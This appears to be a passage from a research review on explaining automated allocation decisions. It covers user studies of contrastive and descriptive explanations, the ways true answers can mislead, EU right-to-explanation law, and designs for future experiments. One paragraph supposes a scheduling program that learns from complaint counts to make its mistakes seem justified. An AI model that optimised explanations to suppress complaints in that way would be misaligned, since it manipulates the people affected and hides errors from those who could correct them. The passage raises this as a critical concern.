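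In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) studied decisions much closer to Ana's. They asked 929 people in Germany to imagine an AI system allocating work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences, supposedly alongside 40 other people, and got what they wanted in half of the cases. Before they learned the outcome, some saw no explanation, some a brief list of the factors the system considered, and some a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of what the others wanted.

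Getting the preferred option had by far the strongest influence on ratings of fairness, trust and acceptance, while the explanations had no apparent influence. For acceptance, the data were about 300 times more likely if explanations had no effect than if they had one, and about 75 times more likely if their effect did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad than if it did. These ratios depend on assumptions about how large an effect might be, so a small effect remains possible.

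This result is hard to reconcile with the workplace research, in which explanations helped most after bad outcomes. But the employees in the pay-freeze study, for example, heard the reasons for a decision that had cost them money. Esch and colleagues' participants read how the system worked before they knew the outcome, and nobody told them why they had missed out on the garden plot. They also knew the decisions would not affect them. The experiment is good evidence that describing a system in advance does little to raise acceptance, but it didn't test "why not" answers given afterwards.

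### What happened when groups saw everyone's preferences

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups divide snacks and drinks to take home. Each person assigned points to the items to show how much they wanted each one, and the website Spliddit worked out a division. Participants saw what everyone got and rated the fairness of their own share and of the group's result from 1 to 7.

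Next, they saw an illustrated explanation of how the program worked and a table of everyone's points for every item, then rated fairness again. Finally, they could try other divisions on screen and discuss with the group whether to change the result.

| Average fairness rating | Result only | After the explanation | After trying changes and discussing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: 44 people who first rated it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
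| Own share: the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's result: 28 people who first rated it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result: the other 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

Across all 71 people, the average rating of their own share fell from 5.38 to 5.19 after the explanation, while the average rating of the group's result rose from 4.79 to 5.04.

Suryanarayana and colleagues misdescribe this experiment in their survey. They list it under rent division and write that participants thought the result unfair when they saw only their own outcome, and fair when they saw everyone's preferences and outcomes. In fact, the groups divided food and saw everyone's items from the start, and most people thought their own share was fair before they read any explanation. Suryanarayana and colleagues also don't mention that the explanation lowered some ratings.

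The table also needs some caution, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. No group rated the result twice without an explanation, so this tendency may account for part of the pattern. Lee and colleagues conclude that the explanation alone did not make dissatisfied people think their own shares were fairer, even though the average in that group rose by about half a point.

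The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. Ratings tended to rise when the table showed that everyone had received about the same number of points. One participant felt sorry for someone who got two items she didn't want, until she saw how much he wanted them. Ratings tended to fall when the totals were uneven. Another participant was fairly content with her share until she saw that her total was much lower than the others'. The explanation seems to have helped people tell even divisions from uneven ones, which is useful even when it makes them less happy.

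The largest gains came after people could try out changes, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. In the interviews, 17 people mentioned realising that the program's division might be the best available. They had in effect worked out contrastive explanations for themselves, using their own foils. But this stage always came last and included a friendly conversation. One woman didn't get the item she most wanted but was touched that someone had offered her two others to make up for it. The experiment can't separate the effect of testing alternatives from the effect of being treated kindly.

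### Tests of contrastive explanations outside allocation

The explanations in these three experiments were not contrastive. Researchers have tested contrastive explanations with robots and software, but nobody in those studies loses a place to somebody else, so the results apply to allocation only indirectly.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) state a favourable conclusion in their title, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. But context-aware systems respond to their surroundings and do not divide anything among people, and intelligibility is different from acceptance.

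Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found that contrast can make an explanation harder to use. Participants predicted the next move of a software agent in a maze. The agent followed random rules, which stood in for behaviour learned by trial and error. A complete explanation was a branching diagram that gave the agent's move in every situation. A contrastive explanation gave the move only where it differed from that of Alice, a player whose strategy participants had memorised, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice.

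The researchers kept the 51 of 87 participants who passed the practice questions. These people answered faster with the complete diagram when both diagrams were large and when the complete one was smaller. When the contrastive diagram was smaller, speed did not differ significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. The contrastive diagram gave no significant advantage even when it was smaller, perhaps because people had to keep Alice's strategy in mind while they read it.

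This does little to undermine contrastive explanations of allocations. The participants had to learn Alice's strategy as well, whereas Ana already knows that she wanted the morning. They also wanted to predict the agent's behavior in general, but a "why not" answer explains one decision.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software that acts on programmed beliefs and goals. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group read a full explanation of each action, one read a contrastive explanation, and one received none. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 of the 161 people who responded. He excluded most of the others for failing attention checks, and 27 because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent.

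People who read contrastive explanations trusted the system significantly more than people who read full ones, but neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who read no explanation. Median ratings out of 5 were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, between 3.0 and 3.2 for both with full explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

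The full explanations may simply have been irritating. When the robot took ingredients from the cupboard, its reasons included that it had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to collect everything it needed. The contrastive version gave only one reason, that all the ingredients were at home. The experiment therefore shows that a short explanation can do better than a tedious one, but it gives no clear evidence that a contrastive explanation is better than none.

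When participants saw both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full version, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but most people would more naturally wonder why it turned the pancake at that moment. The contrastive version left out that reason, which was that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that this mismatch explains the result and recommends letting users name the foil.

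Wu (2024) tested what the thesis calls contrastive explanations based on "allocations" in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In the thesis, "allocations" are the values of variables describing the fire, not shares given to people. Forty students supervised a simulated rescue robot. All of them saw a chart of how each variable affected the robot's decision, and half also saw which changes to the values would have led to the opposite decision. The added information is a counterfactual explanation in the sense used here.

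Students who saw the extra information trusted the robot's abilities more (an average of 5.82 out of 7, against 5.38) but were less satisfied with its explanations (3.59 out of 5, against 3.89). The thesis reports the rise in trust as significant and the fall in satisfaction as not significant, but its test for satisfaction could detect only a rise. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, gives a p-value of about .06 for both results, so the evidence that the extra information lowered satisfaction is about as strong as the evidence that it raised trust.

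These studies differ too much to show for certain what makes an explanation succeed. Explanations have tended to fail when they repeated what people could already see, described a system in general terms, or answered a question nobody was asking. A "why not" answer can avoid all three faults if it addresses the person's own wish and includes a fact they didn't know, such as how much Ben dislikes evenings.

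### Does the allocation deserve to be accepted?

Students in Wu's study, who could overrule the robot, did so in about 6% of decisions with the basic explanation and under 2% with the added one, though this difference was not significant. Even a significant drop would be good only if the robot's decisions were right. Likewise, the weaker wish to complain in Zehtabi and colleagues' study is good only if the decisions were right, because organisations usually learn of their mistakes through complaints.

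People can reject a decision that deserves acceptance. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) starts from this problem, noting that a process may be fair by an objective standard without seeming fair to the people it affects. Research on explaining allocations has paid less attention to the opposite problem, in which people accept a decision they should reject. In their survey, Suryanarayana and colleagues write that explanations need to show that the mechanism as a whole followed principles of fairness, and that the dissatisfied person "needs to make peace with it". This advice is reasonable if the mechanism did follow those principles and they were the right ones. The survey also says that explanations can help people verify that a decision followed the rules, and people who find that it didn't have no reason to accept it.

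A better test of an explanation is whether it raises acceptance of sound allocations and lowers acceptance of faulty ones. Suppose an experimenter told everyone that the goal was the highest total, then showed some people the schedule for Ana, Ben and Cara worth 17 points and others one worth 14. An explanation that raised acceptance of both schedules equally would be merely persuasive, but it would look like a success in an experiment that used only the 17-point schedule.

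No experiment described here carried out this test on an allocation. Esch and colleagues varied whether people got what they wanted, which is a different matter, since a sound allocation can disappoint someone and a faulty one can please them. Hermstrüwer's school-choice experiment compared two matching rules, but people can reasonably disagree about which is fairer. A few other results are relevant:

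- Barile and colleagues combined the same types of explanation with better and worse restaurant choices. Explanations did not make the worst choice more acceptable, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not make it less acceptable either. Its faults may have been too obvious for an explanation to matter.
- In the voting experiment, explanations did more for the winner with the stronger case. That is the right direction, but either candidate could reasonably have won, so neither result was faulty.
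- Lee and colleagues' participants tended to raise their ratings of even divisions and lower their ratings of uneven ones. The researchers did not control which groups got uneven divisions, and evenness is only one idea of fairness.

### How a true answer can mislead

An organisation can mislead people with false answers, and the methods for verifying school matches are meant to catch some of these. True answers can also lead people to accept a bad allocation, and this is harder to detect because every figure is correct.

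A true answer can compare the allocation with a weak foil. In the earlier example, the three apps settled on a schedule worth 14 when one worth 17 was available. If Ben asked why he didn't get the morning, his app could answer that swapping with Ana would lower the total to 13. This is true, but Ben may well give up without finding the better schedule.

Solving the problem again would have revealed the fault, because the best schedule with Ben in the morning has a total 3 points higher. So the "quality first" version of CMAoE can reveal a poor schedule as well as justify a good one, provided that the solver works properly the second time. The "fewest changes first" version could return the swap with Ana and leave the fault hidden.

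The answer can also use a measure chosen because it supports the decision. Suppose a manager gives Ana the morning because they are friends, leaving Ben with the evening and Cara with the night. When Ben asks why he didn't get the morning, the manager replies that Ana gave it a 9 and he gave it only an 8. The reply is true and sounds like a good reason, but the stated goal is the highest total score, and swapping Ana and Ben would raise the total from 14 to 17.

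Software can do the same thing even when nobody intends to deceive. The voting program drops every feature on which the winner is behind, and Georgara and colleagues' program for forming teams picks the property that best justifies the actual team. A program that can search enough measures will usually find one on which the actual outcome looks better than the foil. Designers could reduce this risk by fixing the measure before anyone knows the outcome, or by requiring the program to also report the measures that favour the foil.

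Finally, an answer can be complete and accurate but rely on a goal that nobody agreed to. If Ana, Ben and Cara give the same scores every week, the program will put Cara on nights every week. Each time she asks for the evening, it can correctly answer that the total would fall by at least 3. After ten weeks, Ben's shifts add up to 80 points and Cara's to 30. Her real objection is that the program ignores earlier weeks, and a comparison of two schedules for the same week will never show this. Each answer may make the goal seem more natural, because it presents a lower total as a sufficient reason to refuse her.

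### Can people contest a decision once they know the reason?

One reply is that explanations protect against bad allocations, because people can contest a reason only if they know it. Because Cara knows that the program maximises the weekly total, she can propose that it take past shifts into account, when otherwise she could complain only that she was tired of nights. On this view, the risk of undeserved acceptance is a reason to explain more.

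Lee and colleagues found some support for this. Eight participants discovered that they disagreed with the program's idea of fairness. Spliddit's program looks for the division with the highest product of everyone's points, but one man would have preferred the smallest gap between the highest and lowest totals. He objected only after seeing the uneven result, not when he read the description of the rule. The table of points also helped groups find other divisions that might satisfy people.

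But the same table discouraged some objections. Eleven people found it hard to go against the program's numbers. In one group, someone wanted to give their only item to a member who valued it more, and both were happy with this. A third member pointed out that the giver's total would drop a lot, and the group left the division as it was. Seven people found it hard to say they were dissatisfied when their points suggested otherwise. One woman kept quiet because everyone could see she had received her second choice.

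The explanation also changed whom people blamed. Twelve participants blamed any unsatisfactory result on the people who had entered the points, and one said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". That may sometimes be true, but it can also excuse a poor design. Some participants spread their points widely and others put them all on one or two items, which could lead to very different shares, and a better system might have warned them. Lee and colleagues caution that their interview counts don't show how common these reactions are, but the interviews do show that the same explanation can help one person object and discourage another from objecting.

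The reply is still convincing for answers that give the real reason, compare the outcome with the best version of what the person wanted, and state the goal openly. Hiding the reason would not improve a bad allocation, and it would leave people with less information for challenging it. But the reply doesn't cover the friendly manager's answer, because Ben never learns the real reason. It also assumes that someone will listen to objections. The groups in Lee and colleagues' study could change the division themselves, whereas Cara may have nobody to appeal to except the manager who chose the program's goal.

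Designers' goals also matter. The ridesharing program learned from feedback which facts would satisfy passengers, but its training did not favor facts that would help them spot a bad deal. A scheduling program that learned in the same way from the number of complaints could become very good at making its mistakes seem justified. Lee and colleagues raise a similar worry about designers. Once designers know that openness upsets people who get less, they may treat those people better or show them less information.

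## Do the findings hold for real allocations, and what would test them?

Researchers have studied explanations for at least three real allocation problems: office desks at a bank, rooms in shared homes and placements for refugees. None of these studies measured whether an explanation led people to accept a real decision about themselves. Nobody seems to have published a field trial comparing contrastive and descriptive explanations in school admissions, shift scheduling or housing, so how far the laboratory findings apply is still mostly a matter of judgement.

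### Desks at J.P. Morgan

When staff at J.P. Morgan returned to the office during the pandemic, there were fewer desks than people. Pozanco and colleagues designed EXPRES to explain the resulting schedules. The bank ranked employees' preferences by type, starting with the most important:

1. a minimum number of office days per week
2. a desk on the day of an important meeting
3. a desk on the same day as someone in their working group
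4. a preferred weekday

The scheduler satisfies as many preferences of the first type as possible, then as many of the second as it can without satisfying fewer of the first, and so on down the list.

In the paper's example, Edith prefers Thursdays but has no desk that day. For each of the five people who have one, EXPRES looks for a satisfied preference that explains why they are there and that the bank ranks at least as high as Edith's. If there are several, it picks the most important. It then groups the reasons, so Edith learns, without any names, that three desks went to people who would otherwise have fallen below their minimum number of days, one to someone with a meeting, and one to someone whose working group was in that day.

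This answers Edith's question, but unlike CMAoE, EXPRES never works out what would happen if she came in on Thursday. That matters for the fifth desk, which Fei has in order to be in with Alice, who is in the same working group. George is also in on Thursday, and he is in Edith's group, so giving Fei's desk to Edith would separate Fei from Alice but bring Edith together with George. The swap may be impossible for another reason, such as Edith's limit of two office days a week, but the explanation gives no such reason. The reasons it does give can all be true without proving that Edith could not have had Thursday.

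EXPRES is also least able to explain refusals of people's most important requests, because it can cite only preferences that rank at least as high as the refused request. In simulations with 10 employees, it found no explanation in about 35% of the cases where someone did not get their minimum number of days, but it found 44.5 possible explanations on average for an unmet preferred weekday.

To compare EXPRES with human explainers, Pozanco and colleagues asked 10 people who had made schedules with the bank's tool to explain two refusals to fictional employees. Each explanation took them about three minutes, while EXPRES took less than a second. Another 28 employees then read six explanations of each refusal, three from EXPRES and three from the schedulers, and chose the three they found most satisfying.

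| Explanation | Chosen for first refusal (out of 28) | Chosen for second refusal (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| EXPRES, using the most important reasons | 22 | 23 |
| EXPRES, two other versions | 19 and 14 | 17 and 11 |
| Human, short and general | 17 | 14 |
| Human, two others | 5 and 7 | 8 and 11 |

The EXPRES explanations received 63% of the choices, significantly more than the human ones. But the human explanations were easy to beat, because the schedulers had typed them into a chat window during an interview and the researchers selected them for variety rather than quality. One gave two possible reasons joined by "or". The most popular human explanation of Edith's refusal was that too many people had asked for Thursday. It did better than one of the EXPRES versions, which suggests that some people are content with a short answer.

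All six explanations answered the same "why not" question, so the study did not compare contrastive explanations with descriptive ones. The employees were also judging a fictional colleague's schedule. Pozanco and colleagues left for future work the question of whether explanations make people more satisfied with their own schedules.

### Rent and refugees

In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017) studied people who had used the website Spliddit to divide their own rent. The researchers invited 344 users, and 46 took part for $10 each. Participants saw two sets of prices for the rooms in their own home, with each housemate assigned the same room in both. Both sets were envy-free, but one also made the worst-off housemate as well off as possible.

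The difference could be large. Under one set of prices, a man the paper calls Hugo would pay $21 less than his room was worth to him, while a housemate would pay $825 less than hers was worth. Under the other set, each of the three housemates would pay $344 less. Participants rated the prices that helped the worst-off housemate significantly higher, both for their own share and for fairness to the others.

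Suryanarayana and colleagues' survey lists this as a user study of contrastive explanations because it compares one solution with another. But the participants rated the prices, and the researchers did not vary the explanation. The study is better evidence that people notice a fairer allocation, and improving the allocation may do more for acceptance than improving the explanation. The participants' answers also had no effect on their rent, and the 13% who replied may not be typical.

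The method is still worth copying because the preferences were real, apart from changes of at most 15% to disguise the other housemates' valuations. Spliddit would also be a good place to test explanations. By July 2017 its users had created more than 27,000 rent divisions. The site gave them a descriptive explanation, which stated the fairness guarantees but not how the algorithm worked. It could randomly offer some users a "why not" answer instead.

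Annie MOORE is software that recommends where in the United States the resettlement agency HIAS should place refugee families so that as many refugees as possible find work. Staff can drag a family to another town on the screen and see how the expected number of jobs changes. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021) describes a later version that also accounts for future arrivals. A placement appears in red if later refugees would lose more jobs than the family would gain. These displays work as contrastive explanations in which the staff member supplies the foil, the other town.

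However, the explanation goes to a caseworker who can overrule the software, rather than to the family who must live with the decision. Nobody asks the families where they would prefer to live, so an explanation could not show them why they missed their first choice. Caseworkers also shouldn't accept every recommendation. The designers allow overrides because caseworkers may know about needs that the software doesn't account for, so a good explanation should help them decide when to reject a recommendation.

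Ahani and Trapp (2021), in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, judge such tools largely by whether the people who run the process adopt them. Adoption is a sensible goal, but an organisation can adopt a tool whose decisions its clients resent. In their own example there were few refusals to explain, because the tool, which matches more than a thousand university students to project centres, gave every student one of their top-ranked centres in its first year.

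### How might the laboratory studies mislead?

Most of the laboratory studies recruited students or paid online workers, assigned them preferences, offered them little or no reward for getting what they preferred, and asked for ratings after a single session. Some of these features probably make explanations look more effective than they would be in practice, and others probably make them look less effective.

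The choice of participants probably makes the explanations look more effective than they would be for real allocations. The computer science students in Zehtabi and colleagues' first study would understand "total utility" more easily than most hospital staff. The researchers also discarded answers from people who had misunderstood the problem, whereas an employer has to explain the rota to everyone.

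Assigning preferences to participants has two opposite effects. Someone playing Tal loses nothing when the bed stays out of the storeroom, so she should accept the result more readily than someone who needs the space. Gal and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that goods in laboratory experiments "serve as temporary substitutes for money". But a participant who doesn't care about the bed also has no pressing question about it, and contrastive explanations may have a bigger advantage over descriptive ones when people have their own alternative in mind.

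Higher stakes would probably make people less willing to accept a refusal but more sensitive to the quality of the explanation. In the photocopier experiment, an empty reason worked only for small favours, and in the workplace research, explanations mattered more when people had lost more. Low-stakes laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how well weak explanations work and underestimate the gap between weak and strong ones.

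A single-session experiment can't measure how people react when they lose repeatedly. Cara might accept her first week of night shifts after a good explanation but be furious by her tenth. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how much explanations raise acceptance of rotas, though they could understate it if people learn to trust explanations that prove accurate.

Ratings probably exaggerate the benefit too, because people who answer the same question before and after an explanation can guess what the researcher hopes to see. Ratings can even rise while acceptance falls. A parent who learns a school's cutoff may be more satisfied with the explanation but also more likely to appeal, because she can now see that the school recorded her child's score wrongly. A lack of appeals doesn't necessarily show acceptance either, because people may not appeal if they think it's hopeless.

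Most of these biases apply to both kinds of explanation. They are a good reason to expect explanations to help less in practice, but weaker evidence about which kind would do better.

### What does European law require?

European Union law sometimes requires explanations of automated decisions, whether or not they make people happier. The main ruling came in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). She wanted to know how the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result.

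The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

The judgment also describes counterfactual explanations, though it doesn't use that term. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is one acceptable option in a case like hers, not a general requirement, and the judgment does not require contrastive explanations either.

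For a school place, quoting the cutoff would serve both purposes. A counterfactual answer would show Ana how to manipulate the rota, so her employer could reasonably prefer to explain the goal, the scores of hers that the program used, and why they led to the evening shift.

"Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" would clearly fail the Court's test. "Total utility would decrease" would probably fail too, since it doesn't show people which of their data mattered. A justification based on principles the program never used would also be risky, because the law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

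Ben's scores are his personal data. Under the ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would expose other people's protected data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. So Ana's employer can't refuse all explanation just because Ben has a right to privacy, but Ana has no automatic right to see his scores.

This right applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A rota that a manager genuinely reviews may fall outside it, and one unwanted evening may not be significant enough. The right also has a different purpose from most experiments. The Court wants people to understand a decision so that they can contest it, so an explanation that reduced complaints by leaving out the grounds for them would defeat that purpose.

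The AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". A good descriptive explanation might satisfy this, since the article doesn't mention alternatives.

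Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, lists employment, education and migration among the fields affected. But the regulation does not amend Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, another law firm's note, confirms that obligations the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

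The practical effect of Article 86 is less certain. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that the article has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It may also be unclear whether a simple matching program counts as AI, but the new regulation lists systems "based on search and optimisation" among AI technologies.

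### The missing experiment

The experiment that would fill the main gap needs people with real preferences, allocations that are sometimes faulty, and two explanations that differ only in whether they address the foil. Researchers could hire people for an hour of paid work, let them score the available times, and tell them that a program will choose the schedule with the highest total. The shift example shows how two schedules could produce all the necessary situations:

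| | Sound schedule (17 points) | Faulty schedule (14 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference met | Ben gets the morning | Ana gets the morning |
| Preference unmet | Ana gets the evening | Ben gets the evening |

(Cara works the night in both. The evening is the second choice of both Ana and Ben, so neither has a much worse rank than the other.)

In each of the four situations, half the participants would read a descriptive text and half a contrastive one, which makes eight groups. Ana's texts under the sound schedule could be:

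- **Descriptive:** "You got the evening because you scored it higher than Ben or Cara did. This schedule's total is 17, which is the highest of the six possible."
- **Contrastive:** "You did not get the morning because swapping with Ben would help you less than it would hurt him. The total would fall from 17 to 14."

Each text has 27 words, gives a true reason, and mentions Ben and the total. People who got their first choice would read why they did not get their second, so they would have a foil too, unlike the winners in the ELVIRA experiment.

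The texts for the faulty schedule must also be true. Ben's contrastive text would state that swapping with Ana would raise the total from 14 to 17, which gives him a good reason to object. His descriptive text could state that the total is 14, but not that 14 is the highest possible. The two texts would then differ in information as well as form. This difference is hard to avoid, because telling Ben that a better schedule exists is already a comparison.

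The researchers would then measure acceptance as the voting experiment did, by asking participants whether the result was rightful. Participants could also file an appeal, which would take a few minutes, and the researchers would record who appealed and who turned up for work. Reviewers would correct any faulty schedule that someone appealed, and the researchers would compensate everyone else who had lost out. If contrastive explanations work as they should, they will raise acceptance of the sound schedule among people with unmet preferences and lower acceptance of the faulty one.

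A school district could randomly vary the wording of its refusal letters and count appeals and withdrawals, though it couldn't ethically make faulty allocations on purpose. The test would cost little because the district has to send the letters anyway.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, using the usual 5% two-sided threshold. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

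n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, this formula gives about 175 people per group, or 350 in total. That difference is 0.3 points on a 5-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. By the same formula, a study with 30 people per group, about the size of the groups in Zehtabi and colleagues' first study, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.72 standard deviations or more.

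Showing that contrastive explanations help people with unmet preferences more than those with met ones takes a larger sample. This effect is an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. Estimating it uses four uncertain averages instead of two, so the 2 in the sample-size formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all.

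With eight groups of 350, or 2,800 people, researchers could test for an interaction of that size separately in the sound and faulty schedules. If they could recruit only 1,400, they should probably leave out the people who got their first choice. They could still use the remaining four groups to test whether contrast affects disappointed people differently under a sound schedule than under a faulty one.

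Even these sample sizes may be too small. In the voting experiment, explanations raised ratings by perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 points over no explanation, and the difference between two reasonable explanations is probably smaller. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 785 people per group, or nearly 6,300 across all eight groups.

Appeals are rarer than ratings, so a study of appeals also needs a large sample. If 10% of refused families appeal after a descriptive letter and 7% after a contrastive one, a district would need about 1,360 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large city could reach that number in a year or two.

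The findings would be harder to test in a hospital, because colleagues compare explanations. The hospital would have to give everyone on a ward the same kind of explanation, and people on the same ward tend to give similar ratings. With 20 people per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' ratings, the hospital would need almost twice as many participants.
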